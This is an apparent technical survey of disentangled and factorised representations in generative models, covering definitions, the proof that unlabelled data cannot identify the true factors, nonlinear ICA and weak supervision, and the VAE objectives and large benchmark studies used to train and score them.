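# Disentangled and factorised representations in generative models: how to train them, score them and test what they support

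## What it means for a model to separate the factors behind its data

A disentangled representation encodes each independent property behind the data in a separate part. Researchers call these properties factors of variation. In a photograph of a cup, they might include the cup's position, size and colour, and the direction of the light. The representation, or code, is the set of numbers inside a model that stands for the photograph, and each number is called a latent. If one latent encoded only the cup's colour, and no other latent encoded it, a user could recolour the cup by changing that latent without changing the rest of the picture. Disentanglement is a topic in representation learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how models should encode their inputs, and much of the work concerns models that generate images.

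Most of this work assumes that data arise in two steps, as described in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020). First, a set of factor values **z** is drawn from a probability distribution. Then a rendering process g turns those values into an observation, **x** = g(**z**). For a graphics program, g is the code that draws the picture. For a photograph, it is the physical process involving light, lenses and matter, and nobody has written it down. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that g is smooth and that it is injective, meaning that no two settings of the factors give the same image. Without injectivity, no encoding of the image could always recover the factors.

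A grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with one bright spot at column x and row y, is enough to show most of the ideas. (Bold **x** is the whole image; plain x is the spot's horizontal position.) The image has 1,024 pixel values but only two factors, **z** = (x, y). *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses images of this kind. Apart from a reversal of light and dark, its g gives the pixel at (i, j) a brightness of 255 · exp(−[(i − x)² + (j − y)²] / 4σ²), with σ usually one pixel. The paper varies the position in steps of a tenth of a pixel, which makes 102,400 images, but the 1,024 whole-pixel positions are enough for counting. The raw pixels are also a code for (x, y), but a bad one, because moving the spot by one column changes many pixels at once and every pixel depends on both coordinates.

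### Encoders, decoders and two kinds of generator

An encoder turns an image into a code, and a decoder turns a code into an image. For the spot, an ideal encoder would take in 1,024 pixel values and return two numbers, and an ideal decoder would compute g. An autoencoder trains the two together to compress each image into a small code and reproduce the image from it. This training only requires the code to contain enough information to reproduce the image, and many different ways of encoding the image as two numbers would meet that requirement.

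The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds probability to this scheme. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) presents it as a way to learn a generative model and a matching inference model jointly. For each image the encoder returns a distribution over codes **c**, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the image from a random draw. Training maximises

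E[log p(**x** | **c**)] − KL(q(**c** | **x**) ‖ p(**c**)),

averaged over the images. The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q lies from a fixed prior p(**c**), typically a Gaussian in which all the latents are independent. Users normally take the mean of q as the representation, and this choice has consequences: Locatello and colleagues found that methods which succeed in decorrelating the sampled latents still leave the means correlated.

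*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes generation in diffusion models as a gradual change from noise to data, with coarse structure appearing before fine detail. During training, a program adds noise to images and a network learns to remove it. Applying the network repeatedly, starting from pure noise, then produces a new image. A conditional diffusion model also receives a description of what to draw, such as a text prompt or, in the experiments of Liang and colleagues, the pair (x, y). Such a model has no encoder that compresses the image to a few latents, so Liang and colleagues used the activations of an intermediate layer as the representation. Unlike a VAE, which has to find the factors from images, this network receives them already separated, so the remaining question is whether it keeps them separate in its activations and puts the spot in the right place.

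### Three properties under one name

The field has no agreed definition of disentanglement. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) notes that some authors treat "factorised" and "disentangled" as strict synonyms, while others reserve "factorised" for codes whose coordinates match the true factors. Between them, the terms cover at least three distinct properties.

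One meaning of disentanglement is statistical independence, where the value of one latent gives no information about another, so p(c₁, c₂) = p(c₁)p(c₂). Independence is a property of the code over a whole dataset. A second meaning is that each factor has its own latent. In images of a moving spot, for example, one latent changes when the spot moves sideways and another when it moves vertically. A third meaning is that each factor has its own subspace. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines this through transformations. The code divides into parts, and changing one factor affects one part and leaves the others fixed. A part may contain several latents, or it may be a direction that combines them.

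The spot image shows how these come apart. In every row of the table except the second, all 1,024 positions are equally common.

| Code for the spot image | Independent latents | One latent per factor | Separate subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | yes | yes | yes |
| (x, y), with most spots near the diagonal | no | yes | yes |
| Row and column in a scrambled table of positions | yes | no | no |
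| (x + y, x − y) | no | no | yes |
| Two numbers on a circle for x, two for y | no | no | yes |

The most instructive of these is the scrambled table, which assigns the 1,024 positions at random to the cells of a 32 by 32 table and encodes each image by the row and column of its position's cell. Every pair of latent values occurs equally often, so the latents are independent, and the original position can always be recovered. Yet moving the spot by one pixel can change both latents arbitrarily.

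The second row is the opposite case, and it is closer to real data. Schott and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which hearts happen to be small, although large hearts are possible. A code with one latent for shape and one for size would then have dependent latents, and it seems wrong to penalise it for that. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, object that existing definitions and scores often assume independent factors, which are rare outside the laboratory. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, drop this assumption and characterise factors by how they act on the data, which stays the same however often each combination occurs. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024), however, keeps statistical independence in the definition and adds that each factor must match a distinct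 latent.

In the sum-and-difference code, a sideways move changes both latents, so neither latent represents x alone. But all sideways moves run along one diagonal of the code, and all vertical moves run along the other. Higgins and colleagues accept such a rotated code as disentangled. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) is stricter and requires that a user can set the latents in any combination, like sliders. Sum and difference fail this condition because a spot with x + y = 2 must sit in the corner where x = y = 1, which fixes x − y at 0.

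There are good reasons to let a factor occupy more than one latent. Suppose the image wraps round, so that a spot leaving the right edge reappears on the left. A single number for the horizontal position x must jump somewhere, but the pair (cos 2πx/32, sin 2πx/32) changes smoothly, turning by the same angle with each step sideways. Higgins and colleagues construct this code for a wrapping grid with a coloured object. When they trained a VAE variant on such a world, it gave horizontal position, vertical position and colour roughly one latent each, but did not preserve the wrapping. Under their definition, rotations about the three axes of space cannot be separate factors, because turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order. Orientation therefore needs one multi-dimensional part. When they wrote, researchers already disagreed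 about whether a factor may spread over several latents. Most recent methods and scores assumed one latent per factor, but many other methods did not.

In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) point out that an encoder which returns the same constant for every image never mixes two factors, though its code is useless. They therefore ask for two properties: each part of the code depends on only one factor, and the factors are recoverable from the code. Together these guarantee that each factor can be read from its own part alone. The second property is not enough without the first, because rotating a code preserves all its information but can mix the factors. Being able to read each factor from its own part is not enough either. If a code stores the full pair (x, y) twice, x can be read from the first copy and y from the second,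 although both copies mix the factors.

The last example concerns generation. A code of the form ((x, x), y) meets both requirements but contains x twice, so a setting such as ((5, 9), y), where the two copies disagree, corresponds to no image. An encoder would never produce such a setting, but a person changing latents by hand easily could.

"Disentangled" is worth reserving for codes in which each latent varies with at most one factor, and "factorised" for the wider class in which different factors have separate parts of the code, whether single latents, groups of latents or directions in latent space.

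### Why separation might save data

The main practical argument for separating factors is that a model might then need far fewer training examples. K factors of N values each have N^K combinations. A model that learns each combination as a separate case, using what Liang and colleagues call a coupled representation, needs about N^K examples. A model that recognised the factors as independent might need only about KN, one for each value of each factor. For the spot, with N = 32 and K = 2, that means 64 examples instead of 1,024. With six factors of 32 values each, it means 192 compared with about a billion.

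The smaller number of examples is not guaranteed to be enough. Thirty-two spots placed down the diagonal would show every column and every row once, but x equals y in all of them, so a learner could not tell which coordinate did what. The training set also needs examples that separate the two coordinates. Some evidence suggests that a model given such examples does need less data. Liang and colleagues trained on a mixture of spots and single stripes, each stripe showing one coordinate alone, and measured how much data the model needed to place spots with 60% accuracy. The amount grew linearly with the width of the image, whereas it grew quadratically when they trained on spots alone.

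The same arithmetic appears in work on perception from the 1980s. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) starts from the problem of deciding whether a sensory event reliably predicts reward or punishment, which requires knowing how often the event occurs anyway. If the variables of a sensory code are independent, the frequency of any logical combination of them can be calculated from their individual frequencies. For the spot, 64 probabilities would replace 1,024. Barlow's *Unsupervised Learning* (1989) concludes that such a code makes it possible to form associations with combinations of elements as well as with single ones.

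Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way to search for factorial codes with neural networks. A factorial code represents an input with independent symbols from which the input can be recovered. Because the symbols are independent, the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. In his method, each unit of the code has a predictor that learns to predict its value from the other units, while the unit learns to be unpredictable. One of his motivating examples was object position. Neighbouring pixels belonging to one object vary together, so a factorial code should replace them with something like the object's position, and use different symbols for different objects.

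Statistical independence does not guarantee that a code separates the factors behind the data. Randomly assigning a different ten-bit label to each of 1,024 equally common spot positions produces a perfect binary factorial code, but its bits do not separate the spot's column from its row.

By the time of Bengio, Courville and Vincent's *Representation Learning* (2012), the target had moved from independent symbols to the explanatory factors behind the data. They also distinguished disentangling from invariance, which is easily confused with it. An invariant feature discards what a task does not need, such as the position of a face when the task is to recognise it. A disentangled code keeps both position and identity but stores them separately, which is safer when nobody knows what later tasks will require. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) made the aim more concrete by proposing that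 a simple transformation of the code, ideally one using only a few of its elements, should be enough to recover a factor. Bengio and colleagues regarded how to turn this aim into a training objective as an open and difficult question, since the true factors cannot be determined from the data alone.

### New combinations and new values

One of the general assumptions about the world that Bengio and colleagues listed is that what one learns about one factor mostly still applies when the other factors change. A model for which this holds should cope with images outside its training set, and an image can fall outside that set in three ways.

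Composition means handling a new combination of familiar values. If training included a spot at column 5, row 8, and another at column 20, row 25, the model should also handle one at column 5, row 25. Interpolation means handling an unseen value between seen ones, such as column 16 when training covered columns 15 and 17. Extrapolation means handling a value beyond the training range, such as column 30 when training stopped at column 24. All three are out of distribution, in the sense that training did not cover the value or the combination. The rendering process g stays the same throughout, so a model that had learned g itself, or its inverse, would pass all three tests.

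The shape of a gap in the training data determines which ability it tests. If we remove the spots whose column and row both lie between 13 and 19, each of those columns still appears with other rows, so filling the central square tests composition. If we remove columns 13 to 19 entirely, the model must interpolate x, although every y is familiar. Schott and colleagues split their datasets on the same principle. They withheld a corner of the space of factor values to test composition, values at regular intervals to test interpolation, and all values above a threshold to test extrapolation.

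Separating the factors does not guarantee any of these. A code can give x its own latent but number the columns in random order, so that the midpoint between the values for columns 15 and 17 has nothing to do with column 16. Composition can fail even though both values are familiar, because a decoder that receives x and y separately must still have learned to draw them together.

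## Why unlabelled data cannot settle which factors are the true ones

A program drew the spot images, so we knew in advance that their factors were column and row. Someone who has only a collection of images does not know its factors, and cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones without further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many alternatives that account for exactly the same images. In these alternatives, every factor is a mixture of all the original ones.

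### The rotation argument

The simplest case has two Gaussian factors. Suppose the spot can sit anywhere on a large plane, and its horizontal position z₁ and vertical position z₂, measured from the centre, are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

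u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Rotating the axes does not change distances, so u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and u₁ and u₂ are again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A second rendering process g′ could take (u₁, u₂), rotate it back into (z₁, z₂) and draw the spot as before, which would produce the same images as g with the same probabilities. The factors are horizontal and vertical position under g, but positions along two diagonals under g′. Moving the spot sideways changes both u₁ and u₂, so an encoder that returns **u** is entangled with respect to **z**, and an encoder that returns **z** is just as entangled with respect to **u**.

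This is the same sum-and-difference code, apart from scale and order. Its latents are now independent because the Gaussian distribution of positions has no corners to limit which sums and differences can occur together.

The theorem extends this to any independent factors. Let **z** have d > 1 factors with density p(**z**) = ∏ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the range of the factors onto itself such that f(**z**) has the same distribution as **z**, but ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. The new factors f(**z**) have the same distribution as the old ones, but changing any one old factor changes all the new ones.

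For uniform factors a rotation alone will not do, since it turns the square of possible values into a diamond. The proof therefore goes by way of Gaussians. It replaces each factor with its cumulative probability Fᵢ(zᵢ), which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution, to get independent Gaussians. It rotates these with an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries, and finally reverses the first two steps:

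f(**z**) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(**z**)))).

Only A mixes the factors. If two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, a spot at (0.9, 0.5) has Gaussian values (1.28, 0). The 45-degree rotation turns these into (0.91, 0.91), and mapping back gives (0.82, 0.82). A spot at (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, so a sideways move from 0.5 to 0.9 shifts both new factors from 0.5 to 0.82. The scrambled table of positions also mixed the factors, but with jumps. This map is smooth, so assuming that g is smooth does not rule it out.

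Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinite data cannot show which model has the true factors, because both models give every image the same probability.

### The older result on independent components

The theorem has a predecessor in signal processing. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixed recordings, such as those from microphones that each pick up every voice in a room. If the recordings **x** are a linear mixture of the sources **s**, so that **x** = A**s**, and the sources are not Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources up to order and scale. It cannot do this for Gaussian sources because of the rotation described above, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains.

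In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence is not enough to identify the sources when the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) summarise the construction in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*: for any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function of both that is independent of x₁. Growth charts use such a function. A child's height depends on age, but the height percentile for that age does not, and age and percentile together still give the height. By independence alone, age and height percentile would pass as the true sources, and so would height and the age percentile for that height. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a separate distortion of each variable can give it any distribution. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction in which every new factor depends on every old one.

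### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies when g and the factor distributions could be anything. Real images are more limited, and a learner that prefers some solutions to others might settle on the right one. Locatello and colleagues call these preferences inductive biases and argue that they must fit the data as well as the model, so that the solution the method prefers is the true one. In the uniform example, a preference for simple rendering processes might be enough, because g′ must undo a warp before it draws the spot. That preference would not help in the Gaussian example, where drawing along diagonal axes is no harder than drawing along horizontal and vertical ones. The preferences built into the VAE methods of the time were not enough in the same paper's experiment with more than 12,000 models. The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues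 expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### Three levels of recovery

Factors are identifiable if the data determine them up to a stated set of harmless changes. Some ambiguity always remains. For example, images cannot determine whether horizontal position should be the first latent or the second, or whether it should increase to the left or right. The form of the combined map h, from the true factors to the image and then to its code, specifies exactly what is left undetermined. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes three standard forms of h.

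| Recovery up to | Form of h | A code for the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | h(**z**) = PD**z**, where P reorders and D rescales | (−2y, 3x) |
| A separate distortion of each factor | each latent is a smooth, invertible function of one factor | (y³, eˣ) |
| Any linear mixing | h(**z**) = A**z** + **b**, with A invertible | (x + y, x − y) |

A code that distorts each factor separately is disentangled, but equal steps in a factor can change its latent by very different amounts. If the latent is y³, moving the spot from row 1 to row 2 changes it by 7, and moving the spot from row 31 to row 32 changes it by 2,977. With linear mixing, a sideways step changes the code by the same amount everywhere, but it changes both latents. A theorem that guarantees recovery up to separate distortions therefore does not guarantee that a step in a factor has the same effect across the factor's range.

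### Auxiliary labels

One way to exclude the false solutions is to record an auxiliary variable u with each image, such as the camera, the class of object or the experimental session. The distribution of the factors must change with u, but u does not have to describe them. The factors must also be independent of one another among images with the same u, though they may be dependent overall. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives the example of two signals that both follow a shared angle, each with its own noise. These signals are dependent overall but independent given the angle. The paper itself studies a variant in which each signal has its own auxiliary variable.

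Two groups of spot images show why this works. In group A both coordinates have standard deviation 1. In group B the horizontal coordinate has standard deviation 3 and the vertical one has 1. Rotating by 45 degrees leaves group A unchanged, but in group B the new factors have a correlation of 0.8, so they are no longer independent. A false solution has to fit every group.

Excluding every nonlinear alternative takes more groups. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) considers n factors whose distributions, given u, each have k adjustable parameters, and requires nk + 1 values of u. For Gaussians that change in mean and variance, k is 2, so six factors need 13 groups. The groups must also affect the factors in different ways. If each new group doubled or halved all the variances together, adding groups would not help. Under these conditions,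 and with g injective, the factors can be recovered up to a linear mixing of functions of each factor. Mild further conditions reduce this ambiguity to reordering the factors and distorting each one separately. The important exception is a Gaussian whose mean alone shifts. Each group is then a round cloud, and rotating all the clouds together gives another valid set of round clouds, so the linear mixing remains.

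Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, replaces the fixed prior of a VAE with one that depends on u. On artificial data with five factors and 40 groups of 1,000 samples, it reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) above 0.95. The MCC is the average correlation between factors and latents after matching each factor to one latent. An ordinary VAE and two variants meant to encourage disentanglement did not recover the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed the same guarantee for discrete observations, but later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

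Knowing which observations belong together can also serve as the auxiliary variable. In *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026), the only label is which recorded trajectories came from the same physical system.

### Pairs that differ in few factors

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use pairs of images that share some factors. The first image has factors **z**, and in the second, k of the d factors take new random values while the rest stay the same. Nobody has to record which ones changed. Suppose k is 1 and the spot moves sideways between the two images. Only one latent changes in the true code, but both change in the rotated code, so a model that allows only one latent to change cannot fit the pair using the rotated code.

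The theorem requires g to be smooth with a smooth inverse, the factors to be independent and continuous, and k to be known and fixed. It also requires that the pairs can single out each factor. If S and S′ are the sets of shared factors in two random pairs, there must be some chance, for every factor i, that i is the only factor the two sets have in common. If hue and size always changed together, for example, no pair would separate them. Given unlimited pairs, every model that meets the assumptions and reproduces the data recovers the factors, though their order may differ and each may be distorted separately.

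In practice k is usually unknown and varies. Locatello and colleagues' method compares the encoder's distributions for the two images, latent by latent, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It treats a latent as shared if its divergence lies below the midpoint between the largest and smallest values, and then gives both images the same averaged distribution for that latent. The theorem does not cover this rule, which assumes that at least one factor stayed the same. Even so, in a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, they found that pairs were enough to learn disentangled codes reliably.

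The guarantees become more specific when someone knows which factor a pair shares or changes. According to *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), training on pairs that share a known factor ensures that the factor stays fixed whenever its latent does. Training on pairs that differ only in a known factor ensures that changing its latent leaves the other factors unchanged. Someone using the latents as sliders would want both guarantees.

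### Time order

Video provides a signal without labels, because a factor's past can serve as an auxiliary variable. Permutation-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2017, trains a network to distinguish real pairs of consecutive observations, (**x**(t), **x**(t − 1)), from pairs in which the second observation comes from a random time. To do this well, the network has to represent how each factor depends on its own past. The factors can all have the same dynamics if their dependence on the past is far enough from Gaussian, but Gaussian factors must change at different speeds. For example, if a spot wanders with the same Gaussian dynamics horizontally and vertically, its path rotated by 45 degrees is just as likely, whereas if it drifts slowly sideways and jitters vertically, the rotation is detectable.

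Time-contrastive learning, by the same two researchers, relies on factors whose distributions change over a recording. It cuts the recording into segments and trains a network to classify observations by segment. For the simple distributions it assumes, it recovers the factors' statistics only up to a linear mixing, which linear ICA may then be able to undo. Hyvärinen and colleagues brought both methods into one framework. They train a network to distinguish real pairs of **x** and u from pairs with u shuffled, and prove that this recovers the factors up to a separate distortion of each if at least 2n + 1 values of u affect the factors in sufficiently different ways.

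Time-contrastive learning can also classify segments accurately without separating the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues showed this with data in which one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. On the same data, iVAE, which has to model the whole observation, still recovered the factors.

### Restrictions on the rendering function

Without labels, pairs or time order, identifying the true factors requires assumptions about g. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists several from earlier work, including that g is nearly linear, that it preserves angles or distances, or that it is piecewise linear. Its own method instead requires each factor to influence the observation in a sufficiently distinct way. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) assumes that every latent factor has some measured variables tied to it alone.

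Some plausible restrictions are too weak to identify the factors. Independent mechanism analysis requires different factors to cause perpendicular pixel changes. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that this excludes the classic nonlinear counterexamples, but that nobody has shown it to be enough to identify the factors. For the Gaussian spot, horizontal and vertical steps cause perpendicular changes of equal size, but so do steps along the two diagonals, so the requirement cannot determine which pair is the true one.

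Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, assume that g nearly preserves distances, changing small ones by at most a factor of 1 + δ, and that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. If the decoder also nearly preserves distances and reconstruction is perfect, the code can differ from the factors only by roughly a rotation, reflection or shift. Linear ICA then removes the rotation, leaving only the factors' order and sign undetermined. The result covers uniform factors because the warp in the impossibility proof stretches distances and a plain rotation makes uniform factors dependent. One suitable g in the paper draws a white square that slides sideways, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, larger squares change more pixels per step,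 so g preserves distances only within limits.

The recipe is an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA. The score measures how far each latent encodes only one factor, with a maximum of 1. On four image benchmarks with known factors, ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. On photographs of a robot arm, however, the recipe scored 0.44 and the best specialised method 0.51. The selection among trained models also used factor labels, so these results are a best case for someone who has no labels. On microscope images of cells from unseen batches, ICA improved the detection of six genetic changes by 0.004 to 0.025, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

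Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, allow g to distort distances but assume that it is real analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. They also assume that the factors share a known density with a kink, such as the Laplace density exp(−|s|/b)/(2b), which peaks sharply at 0. With two such factors, the joint density has creases along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. An analytic map cannot create or smooth out a crease, so any such map that preserves the distribution must map this pair of lines onto itself. This rules out a 45-degree rotation, which would move the creases to the diagonals. It also rules out the detour through Gaussians, which uses the cumulative distribution of a kinked density and so is not analytic. Only the factors' order, their signs and a possible shift remain undetermined.

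With 15 factors and one type of mixing, their networks reached an MCC of 0.965 for Laplace factors and 0.514 for Gaussian ones. Cutting off the tails of the Laplace distribution lowered the MCC to 0.484, although the theorem still applied. On a bounded range, analytic functions can approximate the false solutions as closely as one likes, so training cannot reliably distinguish them from the true one. This is a serious limitation for images, where position, size and hue are all bounded.

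### Choosing a signal

If some images have labels for the factors themselves, it makes sense to use them directly, and Locatello and colleagues recommend using limited labels or weak supervision where available. Labels for something else, such as the camera or session that produced each image, suit iVAE, provided there are enough groups and the factors' distributions differ between them in more than their means.

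Training on pairs depends mainly on some factors staying the same within each pair. Neighbouring frames from a fixed camera watching a robot arm often meet this condition, since some joints move while others do not. If the camera shakes and the light flickers, every factor may change in every frame, and a method based on time order is the better choice.

Without labels, pairs or video, an autoencoder followed by ICA is a quick first attempt for bounded factors, and the Laplace method is worth trying if the factors plausibly have sharp peaks and long tails. Training several times and comparing the codes is a useful test of stability, but not of correctness. Nelson and colleagues separate these two properties, and Manring and Huang could measure only stability on real stock returns, where the latents from ten models with a Laplace prior had an average MCC of 0.871 with one another. Only outside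 information could establish whether those shared latents correspond to real influences on the market.

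## Training a model to separate factors

Before about 2020, most attempts to learn factors from unlabelled images used variational autoencoders with a modified training objective. The ordinary objective includes a divergence term, KL(q(**c** | **x**) ‖ p(**c**)). Averaged over a dataset, this term is the sum of three quantities, only one of which measures dependence between the latents. The methods differ mainly in which of these quantities they penalise more heavily.

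### Splitting the divergence

Let q(**c**) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, which is the average of q(**c** | **x**) over all the images, and let q(cⱼ) be the distribution of latent j alone. The prior treats the latents as independent, so the ratio inside the divergence is a product of three simpler ratios:

q(**c** | **x**) / p(**c**) = [q(**c** | **x**) / q(**c**)] · [q(**c**) / ∏ⱼ q(cⱼ)] · [∏ⱼ q(cⱼ) / ∏ⱼ p(cⱼ)].

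Taking logarithms and averaging over the images and their codes gives the decomposition that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) derived in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*:

E[KL(q(**c** | **x**) ‖ p(**c**))] = I(**x**; **c**) + KL(q(**c**) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(cⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(cⱼ) ‖ p(cⱼ)).

The mutual information between image and code, I(**x**; **c**), measures how well the code identifies the image. For 1,024 equally common spot positions, it can reach 10 bits. If a heavy penalty reduced it to 8 bits, a typical code would leave the equivalent of four equally likely positions, and the decoder could only draw a compromise between them.

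The middle term is the total correlation. Despite its name, it measures every kind of dependence between the latents, and it is zero only when they are independent. For two Gaussian latents with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.51 when ρ is 0.8. The last term, the per-latent divergence, keeps the distribution of each latent close to its prior.

### What each method penalises

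β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and others introduced in 2017, multiplies the whole divergence by a number β greater than 1. This pushes the latents towards independence, but it also penalises information about the image. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced β-VAE's poorer reconstructions to this side effect. Disentanglement improves as β rises, but only up to a point, after which the code contains too little information to recover the factors. One of their β-VAE models encoded the position and size of a shape and ignored its orientation.

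Kim and Mnih's own method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. Computing it exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset for every code, so they estimate it with a second network, a discriminator, trained to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. Shuffling takes each latent from a different image in the batch, such as the column from one spot image and the row from another, which removes any dependence between latents. If D(**c**) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a code is real, the average of log[D(**c**) / (1 − D(**c**))] over real codes approximates the total correlation. With this penalty, they obtained better disentanglement than β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality.

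Chen and colleagues penalise the same quantity in β-TCVAE, but estimate it without a discriminator. For a dataset of N images and a batch of M, they use

log q(**c**) ≈ log[(1/NM) Σⱼ q(**c** | **x**ⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the batch. The batch includes the image that produced **c**, which matters because most other images give that code almost no probability. The estimate is biased, but it needs no extra network and no further settings. As β increased, β-TCVAE became more disentangled than β-VAE and remained a better model of the data. Dropping the penalty on mutual information altogether made no significant difference, although *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes the role of that term as controversial.

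DIP-VAE takes a cheaper route. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, push the distribution of codes over the whole dataset towards the prior. The ideal penalty, KL(q(**c**) ‖ p(**c**)), is the total correlation plus the per-latent divergence. Since it is intractable, they penalise covariances instead. In the version called DIP-VAE-I, as Locatello and colleagues write it out, the penalty is

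λ₁ Σ Cov(μᵢ, μⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ (Var(μᵢ) − 1)²,

where μᵢ is the encoder's mean for latent i and the first sum runs over pairs of different latents. DIP-VAE-II does the same for latents sampled from the encoder's distribution. A covariance penalty misses some forms of dependence. If c₁ is symmetric around 0 and c₂ = c₁², their covariance is zero, although c₁ completely determines c₂.

| Method | Weight on mutual information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on per-latent divergence | Main cost |
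|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | Little pressure towards independence |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | Reconstructions lose detail as β rises |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | A second network to train |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | A biased estimate of total correlation |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1, plus a covariance penalty | 1, plus a variance penalty | Some dependence goes unpenalised |

Low total correlation is not enough by itself, since Kim and Mnih point out that an encoder that ignored the image could also bring it to zero. No choice of weights can rule out the 45-degree rotation of the Gaussian spot either, because the rotation changes none of the three terms if the encoder adds equal noise to both latents. When these methods do find the true factors, something other than the penalty must have selected the axes. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, cite studies suggesting that β-VAE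 training implicitly favours decoders whose latents cause perpendicular changes in the image.

### The study of 12,000 models

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues tested how well these methods worked, alongside their proof that unlabelled data cannot determine the factors. They compared β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE and AnnealedVAE, which gradually allows more information into the code during training. They trained each method on seven datasets, with six regularisation strengths (such as values of β) and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had ten latents and the same convolutional architecture, optimiser and batch size, so differences in score could come only from the method, the strength or the seed.

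On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A poor setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one, and no method was consistently best. The percentages depend partly on the study's design, since testing a narrower range of strengths would have reduced the share explained by strength.

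This matters because good runs are hard to recognise without factor labels. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error, the divergence from the prior, the full training objective and the estimated total correlation, but none reliably tracked the disentanglement scores. They also tested whether good settings transfer. In each trial, they picked the setting that scored best with one seed and compared a new run at that setting with a randomly chosen model. The new run did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and metric stayed the same, 62.6% when only the metric changed, 59.3% when only the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both changed. The 80.7% result is of little practical use because choosing the setting requires factor labels for the same dataset.

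Stronger regularisation also tended to lower the total correlation of the sampled latents but raise that of the encoder's means, which people use as the code. This can happen because a sampled latent is its mean plus independent noise, which adds to the latent's variance but not to its covariance with other latents. For example, suppose two means each have variance 0.05 and their covariance is 0.04, so their correlation is 0.8. Noise with variance 0.95 brings the variance of each sampled latent to 1, and the correlation drops to 0.04. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalises covariance between the means and pushes their variances towards 1.

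The study also found no clear evidence that disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed for later tasks. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code, then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They cautioned that few of these models were well disentangled, so the result might not hold for models that are.

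### Discrete codes and stronger decoders

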